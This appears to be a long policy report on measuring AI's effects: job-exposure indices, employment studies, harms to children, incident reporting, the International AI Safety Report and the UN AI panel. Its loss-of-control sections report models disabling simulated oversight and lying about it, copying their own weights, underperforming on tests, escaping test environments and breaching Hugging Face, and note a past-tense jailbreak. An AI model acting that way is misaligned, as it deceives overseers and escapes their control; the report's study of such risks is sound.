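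Governments also can't assume that each new model will be more persuasive than the last, so the only way to know is to test each one. In the *Science* study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had a larger effect than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are thought to be much bigger models. Researchers could save time by repeating only the AI part of an old experiment with each new model and reusing the results from the human persuaders. But participants recruited a year later may differ from the original ones, and the comparison could be biased because participants would no longer be randomly assigned between the AI and the human persuaders. A small new control group each time would at least show whether the participants had changed.

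## Statistics, surveys and incident reports on AI's effects

A trial shows how AI affects its participants on a task chosen by researchers. Governments also need to know how AI affects everyone else. They can use AI's abilities to estimate which jobs it might change, which gives an early answer but depends heavily on assumptions about how people work. Or they can count what has already happened, using business surveys, payroll records and reports of harm.

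### Nine scales of human ability

The OECD built its AI Capability Indicators for policymakers, who may not know how to interpret benchmark scores. Each of the nine indicators is a five-level scale for one broad human ability. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving web pages, and level 5 means AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales over five years, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024.

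The experts base their ratings on formal tests where they can, along with competitions and studies of individual systems. Language and vision have decades of benchmarks, but social interaction and creativity have few formal tests, so ratings in those areas depend more on judgement. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives the ratings as of November 2024, with the experts' reasons.

| Ability | Level | What AI still lacked |
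|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Sound analytical reasoning, freedom from invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | Good social perception |
| Problem solving | 2 | Reliability on problems described in ordinary language |
| Creativity | 3 | In language models, ideas far from existing human work |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Ability to evaluate its own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Learning from interaction with the world |
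| Vision | 3 | Ability to cope with large changes in lighting and objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Ability to work in cluttered, changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Reliable multi-step work and cooperation with people |

No single system has this profile. The experts give AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program, as their example of level 3 creativity and put large language models at level 2. The problem-solving rating is based on specialised programs for work such as logistics planning.

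The levels are also inexact. In one chapter, the OECD assigns a level to a system if it reliably shows most aspects of the ability described at that level, while in another it describes AI at a given level as able to simulate all of them. Language models got level 3 for language under the looser rule, even though the experts thought they reasoned poorly, invented facts and could not keep learning. The same level can also mean different things on different scales. The experts expect AI to stop inventing facts at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but they place the ability to evaluate knowledge critically at level 3 of the metacognition scale.

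The bigger problem is the ratings' age, since they describe models such as GPT-4o and predate all the agents that completed UK AISI's simulated network attacks in 2026. The OECD planned its first update for the start of 2026. Its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* listed two priorities for the year, updating the ratings and linking AI's abilities to the tasks in people's jobs. By June the work on job tasks had led to a new measure of job exposure, but the publications on the project's page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, included no new ratings.

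### From abilities to exposed jobs

The new measure, *The OECD AI exposure measure*, compares the level each occupation requires on the nine scales with AI's rating. If a job needs level 4 in social interaction and AI is at level 2, AI falls two levels short. The smaller the gap across all the scales, the higher the job's exposure. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports that, among roughly 900 occupations, office and administrative jobs have the smallest gap, at 0.8, followed by production jobs at 2.0. Legal and teaching jobs are at 5.8.

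These gaps are based on ratings from November 2024. Wealth Professional reports that if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one more level, exposure would extend to computing, mathematics, business and finance. Because models have improved so much since those ratings, that scenario is probably a better guide to 2026 than the main results.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, starts from tasks instead of abilities. With a Polish research institute, it took nearly 30,000 task descriptions from Poland's official list of occupations. It then sampled 2,861 tasks and asked 1,640 Polish workers how far generative AI could automate those from their own broad line of work. It converted their answers to a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

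Experts reviewed 608 of the workers' scores and changed many. For example, they cut the score for one welding task from 0.43 to 0.05 because generative AI cannot weld. Two AI models then reconciled the workers' scores with the experts'. Using these scores as examples, an AI model scored every task in the international classification of occupations, and the researchers checked by hand the scores that had changed most since their 2023 study.

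Data entry clerks are an example of how task scores become a category. The classification gives them five tasks. Singulariki's *Data Entry Clerks*, a page on a site that republishes the ILO's data, lists entering numbers, codes and text into a computer as the most exposed, with a score of 0.74. The five scores average 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

The ILO puts an occupation in its top category, Gradient 4, if its average is at least 0.6 and its average minus its standard deviation is at least 0.5. Data entry clerks qualify easily, with an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.03. General receptionists average 0.57, which puts them in Gradient 3. Their standard deviation is 0.17, so some of their tasks are much harder to automate than others. Cashiers and ticket clerks average only 0.39 but still count as exposed, because adding their standard deviation of 0.14 gives 0.53,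 above the 0.5 cut-off for Gradient 1.

The ILO gives every task equal weight because the classification has no information on how long each takes. A data entry clerk's score of 0.70 therefore does not mean that AI can do 70% of the clerk's work. The categories also exaggerate small differences. Web developers, at 0.60, are in the top category, while translators, at 0.59, are in the next one down.

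By this method, 24% of the world's workers are in exposed occupations, from 11% in low-income countries to 34% in high-income ones. Only 3.3% of workers worldwide are in Gradient 4. In high-income countries, 9.6% of employed women and 3.5% of employed men are in that category, largely because women hold more of the clerical jobs.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gets much higher figures. In *Gen-AI* (2024), Cazzaniga and colleagues estimated that 40% of jobs worldwide are highly exposed, including 60% in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries. They adapted a measure by Felten and colleagues that compares what AI can do with the abilities each occupation needs. They also estimated whether AI is more likely to assist the worker or take over the work, based on factors such as how serious mistakes would be and how much training the job requires. For example, judges and data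 entry clerks are both highly exposed, but society is more likely to insist on keeping human judges.

Much of the difference between the two organisations' estimates comes from the thresholds they use. The IMF counts an occupation as highly exposed if it scores above the median occupation, so half of all occupations qualify however capable AI is. The ILO uses fixed cut-offs. A minister who hears that 60% of jobs are exposed should therefore ask what the share would be under another rule.

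The choice of method can reverse the ranking of jobs. The ILO's *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) compares several measures with American wages. Frey and Osborne's measure, which predates generative AI, has a correlation of −0.56 with pay, so it ranks low-paid workers as most at risk. It relied on experts who assumed that AI would remain unable to do creative and analytical work. The measure by Felten and colleagues has a correlation of +0.54, so it ranks well-paid workers highest. Production jobs are also among the most exposed in the OECD's measure, which includes robots, but among the least exposed in the ILO's, which covers only generative AI.

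None of these measures accounts for whether automation would be profitable. A firm may keep a clerk because the software costs more or because customers prefer a person. If AI makes a service cheaper, the firm may also sell more of it and hire more people. As the ILO stresses, exposure scores cannot predict job losses. They are more useful for deciding which occupations to watch and which offices a labour ministry might survey first.

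### Who uses AI

Exposure to AI matters little until people use it, and official surveys show that use is growing rapidly. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) cites OECD figures showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. A third of individuals in OECD countries used generative AI in 2025.

Another OECD survey, which Inc. Arabia reported, found that 61% of small and medium-sized firms used AI. That is three times the official rate for all firms, even though small firms usually adopt new technology later than large ones. The likely reason is that the survey recruited its 2,018 firms, in 12 countries, through online platforms, and firms that do business on such platforms are probably keener on software than other firms. National statistics offices draw samples from registers of all businesses, so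 their figures are a better guide to how common AI use is.

Survey wording also affects the results. The US Census Bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services, so a bakery that used a chatbot only for its accounts could reasonably answer no. When the bureau changed the question to cover any business function, the reported rate of AI use jumped, though firms had not suddenly changed what they did.

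The share of firms using AI also does not show how many workers it affects. Suppose one firm has 10,000 employees and nine others have ten each. If only the large firm uses AI, the adoption rate is 10%, but 99% of the employees work for a firm that uses it. Those employees may not use it themselves, and the survey of small firms found that 76% were still early-stage adopters.

### Young workers in America and Denmark

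Employment records can show whether jobs exposed to AI are disappearing. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. According to the summary in *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13% relative to less exposed peers. Later versions of the study found a slightly larger fall. Wages changed little, and the decline was concentrated in occupations where AI tends to automate work instead of assisting with it.

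For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers about their use of chatbots, in occupations such as software development, teaching and customer support. They then linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but neither their earnings nor their hours changed detectably.

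| | American study | Danish study |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Millions, across occupations | About 25,000, in 11 exposed occupations |
| Period | To 2025 | To 2024 |
| Measure of AI | Exposure of the occupation | Reported use and employers' policies |
| Comparison | More and less exposed jobs, by age | Users and non-users, before and after |
| Main outcome | Number of people employed | Earnings and recorded hours |
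| Result | Relative fall of 13% or more at ages 22–25 | No average effect above 1–2% |

The American figure is relative. If employment fell by 6% in exposed jobs and rose by 8% in the others, the relative fall would be 13%, since 0.94 / 1.08 is about 0.87. More than half of that gap would come from growth in the other jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also infer AI's role from workers' occupations, without knowing which employers used it. They compared workers within the same firm, so a general downturn at that firm cannot explain the result. A shock that hit junior programmers at every firm could explain it, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom or higher interest rates, but the pattern persisted when they excluded technology companies.

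The Danish study has better data on who used AI, but it is less able to detect a drop in openings for beginners. Most of its estimates follow people who already had jobs, so they leave graduates whom nobody hired out of both the user and non-user groups. Humlum and Vestergaard also compared whole workplaces, where weaker hiring could show up, and found no clear effect there either.

The effects could be too small to detect at that level. If workers aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation and their number falls by 13% while everyone else keeps their job, total employment falls by only about 1%. That is close to the smallest effect the Danish data could rule out. Both results could therefore be right even if the two countries were identical.

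They are not identical, and the American records run later, into 2025, when models were better and more firms had built them into their work. Employment protection is a weaker explanation than one might expect, since Danish firms can dismiss workers fairly easily by European standards.

Other American evidence supports the idea that AI affects hiring first. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) found that junior employment fell at firms adopting generative AI relative to other firms, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more. Gmyrek and colleagues also cite a 21% fall in postings for work such as writing and coding, relative to manual work, after generative AI arrived.

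AI has probably reduced openings for young Americans in some exposed jobs, though by less than the headline figure if other causes contributed. There is little evidence that it had reduced the pay or hours of established workers in Denmark by 2024. Researchers could test these effects better by following Danish school-leavers and graduates into their first jobs, or by linking American payrolls to records of which employers use AI and when they started.

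### Harm to children

Nobody keeps records of abuse comparable to employers' payroll records. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) finds that AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes now circulate more frequently online, and that women and children suffer most from them. But how often material circulates does not show how many children it affects, because one image may appear on many sites and many private images may never reach an investigator.

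Household surveys can give a better estimate of how many people are harmed. UNICEF, Interpol and ECPAT, a network of organisations against child sexual exploitation, surveyed children in 11 countries. In February 2026 UNICEF reported that at least 1.2 million children in those countries had had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the previous year, including one child in 25 in some countries.

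Such totals are projected from samples. In a survey of 1,000 children, a rate of one in 25 would mean 40 had said yes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 5%. A national total could therefore easily be a quarter too high or too low. Some children do not know that someone has made an image of them, and others will not tell an interviewer. Both lower the estimate, so "at least" is a fair description.

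Reports from companies are much harder to interpret. The main American clearing house, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. Bloomberg reported that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had scanned data it gathered for training AI. The increase therefore mostly reflects one company's search for old material and is little evidence of how many children were newly harmed.

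Evidence on chatbots and mental health is even more limited. The United Nations panel links models that reinforce users' beliefs, true or false, to severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths. Such cases show that the harm can happen and may reveal how. To estimate how often it happens, researchers would need to know how many vulnerable young people use chatbots and how many would have come to harm without them.

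### Counting incidents

The OECD tries to record harms of every kind in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Software searches news reports from around the world, groups articles about the same event and classifies them. The OECD calls an event an incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm, directly or indirectly, and a hazard if it could plausibly have led to harm. By these definitions, it is an incident if a self-driving car hits a cyclist and a hazard if the car swerves just in time.

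The monitor is quick and costs companies nothing, but it only covers incidents that journalists report. A fatal crash is likely to make the news, but a rejected loan application is not, even if the software has wrongly rejected thousands. It is also unclear what should count as one event. For example, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé mention recent incidents in which agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their test environments, but they link to a single entry, dated 8 October 2026.

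Mandatory reporting could reveal cases that never reach the press. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to tell national authorities about serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights. Providers normally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only ten if someone has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

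This reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it will start when the Act's high-risk rules do. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the law lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most powerful ones, have had a separate duty to report serious incidents. The European Commission can now enforce this duty. But the law does not always cover near misses. The July 2026 attacks by agents in UK AISI's tests did no known harm, so a similar event in Europe might not count as a serious incident, though it would fit the OECD's definition of a hazard.

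Even if every incident were reported, calculating the rate of harm would also require the number of users. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot in one year and ten in every million are harmed, or 1,000 people. Journalists report 5% of these cases, or 50. The next year, 300 million people use it and the rate of harm halves to five in every million, so 1,500 people are harmed. Journalists have become more interested and report 10% of the cases, or 150. The number of reports has tripled, although each user is half as likely to be harmed.

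A regulator needs to know both the number of victims and the rate of harm. It would conclude from the reports alone that the product had become much more dangerous, and it would overlook 500 more victims if it looked only at the rate. To work out both figures, it needs the number of users and an estimate of how many cases go unreported. Aviation authorities can divide accidents by flights because airlines record every flight. AI companies have comparable records of use, but they decide for themselves how much to publish.

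Incident reports are most useful for learning what can go wrong. One well-documented case may be enough to justify a fix, and a tester can then check whether other models fail the same way.

### People and places outside the data

Developers' logs could fill several of these gaps. Anthropic has analysed millions of conversations with Claude and matched them to the tasks in American occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to distinguish jobs that AI automates from jobs in which it assists workers. But the OECD notes that this approach covers only chats with a language model, and one company's customers may not resemble another's. Governments cannot routinely link such logs to employment or health records, and linking them would raise serious privacy questions because people tell chatbots things they would not tell a statistics office.

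Informal work is a larger gap. Street traders, domestic workers and people on small family farms seldom appear in payroll records, and in low-income countries they make up most of the workforce. If people start using a chatbot to write letters they used to pay a shopkeeper's nephew to write, payroll records will not show his lost income. Labour force surveys do include informal workers, but few ask about AI.

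Exposure scores do not solve this problem, because researchers mostly derive them from tasks in richer countries. In the ILO's global index, for example, the published explanation for data entry clerks' top score refers to Poland's good digital infrastructure. Gmyrek and colleagues used skills surveys from 46 countries and found that workers in developing countries do much less non-routine analytical work than people with the same job title in rich ones. They conclude that the usual measures overstate AI's effects in developing countries.

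They also found that workers whose jobs AI could automate usually have internet access, even in poor countries, while many workers whom AI could help do not. Clerical work has often been a route into good jobs, especially for women. A poor country could therefore lose some of these jobs to AI before most of its workers gain much from it, and an average exposure score would not show this.

Language differences also make AI's effects harder to track. The United Nations panel notes that the data and expertise needed to evaluate AI, including data covering different languages, are concentrated where companies build it. A chatbot that gives sound medical advice in English may give worse advice in Hausa, and an incident monitor that relies on news reports will probably miss the consequences if few journalists cover them. Household surveys are slow and expensive, but their interviewers already speak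 local languages and visit people outside formal employment. Adding a few questions on AI to these surveys would be one of the cheaper ways to learn about such effects.

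## The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit, reviews trials, surveys and model tests together. Each of these studies covers a narrow question, and few ministers have time to read them all. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chairs the report. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, about a year after the first, and cites more than 1,400 works, all from before December 2025.

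### How the review is made

More than 30 people write the text, led by Bengio, two lead writers and the chapter heads. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The team then sends a combined draft to an international advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept. More than 100 experts took part in the second edition.

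Bengio and colleagues report that 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of the panel. The members gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. Nominating a member therefore did not amount to endorsing the findings. BISI overstates both the number of countries and their commitment when it describes the edition as "backed by over 30 countries".

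The 29 included China, India, Japan, Brazil, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine, Britain and several EU members, but not the United States. It had supported the first edition, but Bengio confirmed that it declined to back the second. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), from three months earlier, still listed panel members from 30 countries, which fits an American departure. American researchers stayed heavily involved, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the draft, so the science probably suffered little from the government's absence. But the edition is now a weaker basis for negotiation, because the country that produces most leading models has not accepted it as a common starting point.

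Britain has an unusually large role in the report. UK AISI shares the secretariat's work with Mila, an AI institute in Montreal where Bengio is scientific adviser, and the Crown owns the copyright. The companies that review the draft also make the products it assesses. Bengio has the final say over the text, which limits the influence of both Britain and the companies.

The writers may not recommend policies. They can report, for instance, that companies seldom disclose what data they train on, but not that a government should require them to. This rule makes it easier for countries with very different laws to take part. The second edition concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable models, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. The first also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage.

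### What general-purpose AI can do

Bengio and colleagues call AI's abilities "jagged". In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Yet a pop-up advertisement could stop an AI agent from completing its task. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

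The edition also lists things that most experts agreed AI could not do. Later results have overtaken several of its statements about capabilities.

| Statement in February 2026 | Later result |
|---|---|
| Agents complete software tasks of about 30 minutes with 80% success | Cyber tasks of about 14 hours with 80% success, on a larger computing budget |
| Agents cannot reliably carry out long, multi-stage cyberattacks | Claude Mythos Preview finished a simulated 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts |
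| AI cannot solve mathematics problems that need novel insight | AI has proved several famous open conjectures |

The forecasts are also dated. Bengio and colleagues project that if the length of software tasks agents can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Starting from half an hour at the end of 2025, this rate gives about 5 hours at the end of 2027 and 58 hours, or seven working days, at the end of 2029. UK AISI's 14-hour figure is already well above the 5 hours calculated for 2027, although it comes from different tasks.

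The edition uses four OECD scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Bengio and colleagues consider all four plausible and do not say how likely each is. The stalling scenario assumes that abilities stay largely unchanged after 2025, an assumption that the results of 2026 have made very hard to defend. The acceleration scenario depends mostly on whether AI speeds up AI research. In a pilot study, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20% that two years would bring as much progress as six recent years did, while skilled general forecasters gave 8%.

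The edition gives two different forecasts of how much the computing power used to train the largest models could grow by 2030. The figure is 125-fold in the summary of future capabilities but roughly 3,000-fold a few pages later. At the recent rate of five times a year, computing power would grow 125-fold in three years and roughly 3,000-fold in five, so the two forecasts seem to start from different dates.

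### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

On cyber misuse, Bengio and colleagues are most confident that AI helps people find flaws in software. In a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real programs. There is also evidence of criminal use. In November 2025, an AI company reported that an attacker had used AI to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion.

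The International AI Safety Report is less certain about how much harm AI has added. It says AI "very likely" contributed to the recent rise in phishing and deepfakes, but judges that AI played only a limited part in the rise in data theft. Better detection could also explain some of the increase in reported attacks. Much of the evidence comes from AI developers and security firms, which see only some attacks and choose what to publish. Experts also disagree about whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

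In February, nobody had reported general-purpose AI carrying out a real-world attack from start to finish. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The February edition is therefore no longer a good guide to how independently AI can attack real systems.

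There is strong evidence about the knowledge in AI models that is relevant to biological weapons, but little good evidence about what people could do with the models' help. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of specialists at finding faults in virology procedures. But early trials with human participants found that using a model improved their performance little or not at all. Those trials were small, may have recruited the wrong people and used models that soon became outdated. A later trial, published by Anthropic, found that models without safeguards helped participants substantially more than the internet alone. UK AISI's study of novices writing laboratory instructions also suggests that models can help.

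These trials all have to use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, because real weapons work could break national laws and international treaties. Some experts argue that the need for equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures would still stop most novices. Others worry more about people who already have the skills and would work faster with AI.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025. Anthropic, for example, had found no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 needed them, but could not rule out that it did. The safeguards are evidence of the companies' uncertainty, not proof that the models could help someone build a weapon.

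Specialised biological tools have far less protection against misuse. One study the edition cites rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study found safeguards on only 3% of 375 tools.

### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. They argue that this could happen only if a system had the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity, such as one with access to cloud computers.

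The report's evidence on loss of control comes mainly from laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. In the same research, one model copied what it took to be its own parameters to a new server. Some models also scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after learning that a high score would restrict their use. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems showed early signs of the abilities relevant to loss of control, but not at a level that would allow it.

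Experts disagree more about this risk than about any other in the edition. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The International AI Safety Report gives no probability. It describes the likelihood as uncertain and the severity as potentially extreme, which both groups can accept because it leaves their disagreement unresolved.

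In September 2026 the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, found that all three conditions were present together in the Hugging Face breach. This supersedes the February finding that researchers had seen such behaviour only in rudimentary, mostly experimental forms. But people stopped the agents, so the breach was not a loss of control by the February definition. The UN brief's definition is broader and covers any case in which humans cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system. Whether the risk has materialised therefore depends on which definition is used.

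### Jobs and human judgement

The edition cites studies that found no overall effect on employment in Denmark and the United States, and others that found fewer jobs for young workers in occupations exposed to AI. It also uses evidence from online freelancing, where employers can change whom they hire within days. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, but another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%.

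Most studies find that AI makes workers more productive, by 20–60% in controlled experiments and 15–30% in most experiments at real workplaces. There are exceptions. In one trial, AI slowed experienced programmers down by 19% on complex tasks, though they believed it had sped them up.

Economists disagree about how AI will affect jobs and wages mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. If people keep an advantage in many tasks, new work may replace the old, as it did after earlier waves of automation. But if AI can eventually do nearly everything more cheaply, wages and employment could fall a long way. Today's employment figures are not enough to show which is more likely, because they reflect the effects of models far less capable than that.

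A newer concern is that people lose skills they no longer practise. In one clinical study, doctors who had worked with AI for several months were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. Bengio and colleagues treat such findings cautiously because few studies have followed people long enough to tell a temporary adjustment from a lasting loss.

### How the risks can be managed

The International AI Safety Report concludes that no single safeguard is reliable. In one study, users got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. In another, warning labels on AI-generated videos raised the share that viewers correctly identified from 10.7% to only 21.6%.

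The edition therefore describes "defence in depth", in which developers and governments combine several imperfect measures. If three hypothetical safeguards each stopped 90% of attacks and failed independently, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. But if the same trick defeated all of them, the second and third would add no protection against it. Layering thus helps more when the safeguards have different weaknesses. A filter on a chatbot and a check on orders of synthetic DNA are unlikely to share a weakness, but two filters trained on the same examples may well share one.

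AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* reports that the number of companies with frameworks for managing risk more than doubled in 2025, but that it was uncertain how well they worked in practice. The frameworks also cover different risks and set different thresholds for action.

Some harm will occur anyway, so Bengio and colleagues also discuss how societies can withstand it, such as by keeping offline backups and stocks of vaccines. Few studies have tested whether these measures work against harms from AI. They also receive far less money than AI itself. UK AISI's grants for protecting societal systems came to at most £4 million, while OpenAI and its partners pledged $500 billion over four years for data centres.

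### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say the evidence dilemma arises because models improve from month to month, while researchers need time to measure the models' effects and legislatures often take years to pass a law. Policymakers must therefore act on weak evidence or leave the public exposed while they wait for better evidence.

One argument for acting early is that some steps, such as releasing an open-weight model, can't be reversed. Another is that evidence of risks may not emerge by itself. Companies keep much of what they know private, and some of the harm from their products falls on other people, so they have limited reason to look for evidence of it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make this argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They warn that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks, and they note that tobacco and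 fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper was also one of the edition's writers.

People who would wait to regulate AI can point to rules that became outdated. Some governments decide which models to regulate by the computing power used in training, but developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers. A broad restriction on cyber tools could also hold back defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor, who both contributed to the 2026 edition, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that drastic measures designed for superintelligent AI would make matters worse if AI spread slowly, like earlier technologies. They prefer policies that make society more resilient whichever view is right.

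Both positions depend on probabilities that nobody knows. A safeguard that costs £10 million a year and would prevent a £1 billion accident is worth having if the chance of the accident is above 1% a year. Waiting makes sense only if new evidence is likely to move the estimate across that threshold before the accident happens. That may happen for phishing, where data accumulate quickly. For loss of control, experts may still disagree about whether the chance is above the threshold when a decision has to be made.

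Both camps support measures that produce evidence. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that help people identify and study risks, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself. Requiring companies to report incidents or disclose their safety tests is a small burden compared with banning a product, and a government can repeal the requirement if it proves useless. Several jurisdictions, including the EU and China, began to introduce such measures in 2025. A government may still learn from the reports that it should have acted earlier, so these measures do not remove the dilemma.

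### What a broad review adds

Single studies are easy to misuse. A minister could cite only the Danish study to dismiss concerns about jobs, or only the American payroll data to raise the alarm. A minister citing a review that covers both would have to address both results. A broad review can also show how a problem in one field weakens conclusions in another. For example, if models can tell when they are being tested, low scores are less reassuring about both biological weapons and loss of control. Because each section lists what researchers do not know, governments can also use the edition to decide which studies to fund.

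However, the wording often makes it hard to tell how large a disagreement is. "Some experts" could mean half the field or three people, and the edition seldom makes clear which. The references show who has published a view, but not how many experts share it. The forecasting study is more informative because it gives separate figures for each group of forecasters. The writers could give similar figures elsewhere by polling the contributors and publishing the spread of answers, which would not require them to recommend any policy.

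Bengio's own statements are much more alarmed than the agreed text. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he described an "unprecedented threat" and accused AI companies of offering "no convincing technical solutions" to catastrophic risks. Some of the difference is due to the events of that summer. But the edition does not necessarily represent the chair's views, according to its disclaimer, so its calm tone is not a sign that its authors are calm.

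The report's other weakness is that it goes out of date quickly. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl acknowledged in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly publication was too slow, and introduced shorter Key Updates. The first, on capabilities and their implications for risk, appeared on 15 October 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025). The second, on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November. In AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio called the first update a "snapshot" and a bridge to the next full edition.

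These updates helped less than their speed suggests. The first came nine months after the edition it updated, and both came before the second edition, so neither could correct it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only nine weeks after the second edition's release, and the statements about long cyberattacks were soon out of date. The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach is closer to what governments need in such cases, because it covers a single event and came out within months. But the brief was an advance, unedited version, and faster publication usually leaves outside experts less time to find mistakes.

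Short updates work best for figures that change quickly and are easy to check, such as the length of the longest task an agent can complete. They are less useful for questions such as how AI affects novices' work in a laboratory, because the delay comes from running the trial and governments need newer studies more than newer summaries.

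## The UN scientific panel's first assessment

The United Nations has tried to combine the long review with the quick update. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must write a broad report every year and can issue shorter briefs on single subjects whenever it sees a need. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, and the United Nations published the panel's Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026. The report covers farming, neglected languages and children's rights as well as dangerous capabilities, so it is much broader than the second *International AI Safety Report*. The panel also had much less time to prepare its report.

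### Forty experts and three months

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, according to the United Nations. They first met in March. Over the next three months they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. They elected two chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. China and the United States each have two members, the most the resolution allows, and Russia has one. China and Russia are outside the international network of testing institutes, which makes the panel one of the few official bodies where Chinese, Russian and American experts assess AI together.

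Members of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Staff from UN agencies help with the drafting, but the panel stated in September that its findings do not need UN approval. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. Skipping that step let the AI panel finish its report in three months and kept diplomats from editing the wording, but it also means that no government has committed itself to the findings.

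The assessment represents a "broad consensus", and individual members do not have to endorse every finding. The panel's mandate is to record scientific disagreement as well as agreement, but the assessment seldom shows where its own members disagreed. According to the Millennium Project (2026), a futures research group, Bengio said in May that the members worried much more about present harms, inequality and concentrated power than about hypothetical risks. He also said he expected the report to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might follow. The published version does discuss loss of control, so the sceptics presumably made some concessions, but readers cannot tell how many still object.

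The resolution limits the panel to the "non-military domain", so the panel leaves out autonomous weapons. It also considers chemical and biological misuse only by private groups, not by militaries. This boundary is hard to maintain in cybersecurity. The panel describes AI models finding flaws in widely used operating systems, and an army could exploit those flaws as easily as a criminal could.

### From test scores to children's rights

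The panel begins with rising benchmark scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for general-purpose models, the best result rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, according to the company Scale AI's leaderboard. The best result on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Epoch AI, the source of that figure, also estimates that frontier models have improved nearly twice as fast since April 2024, with the best models now gaining 15.3 points a year on its index of about 40 benchmarks, up from 8.1.

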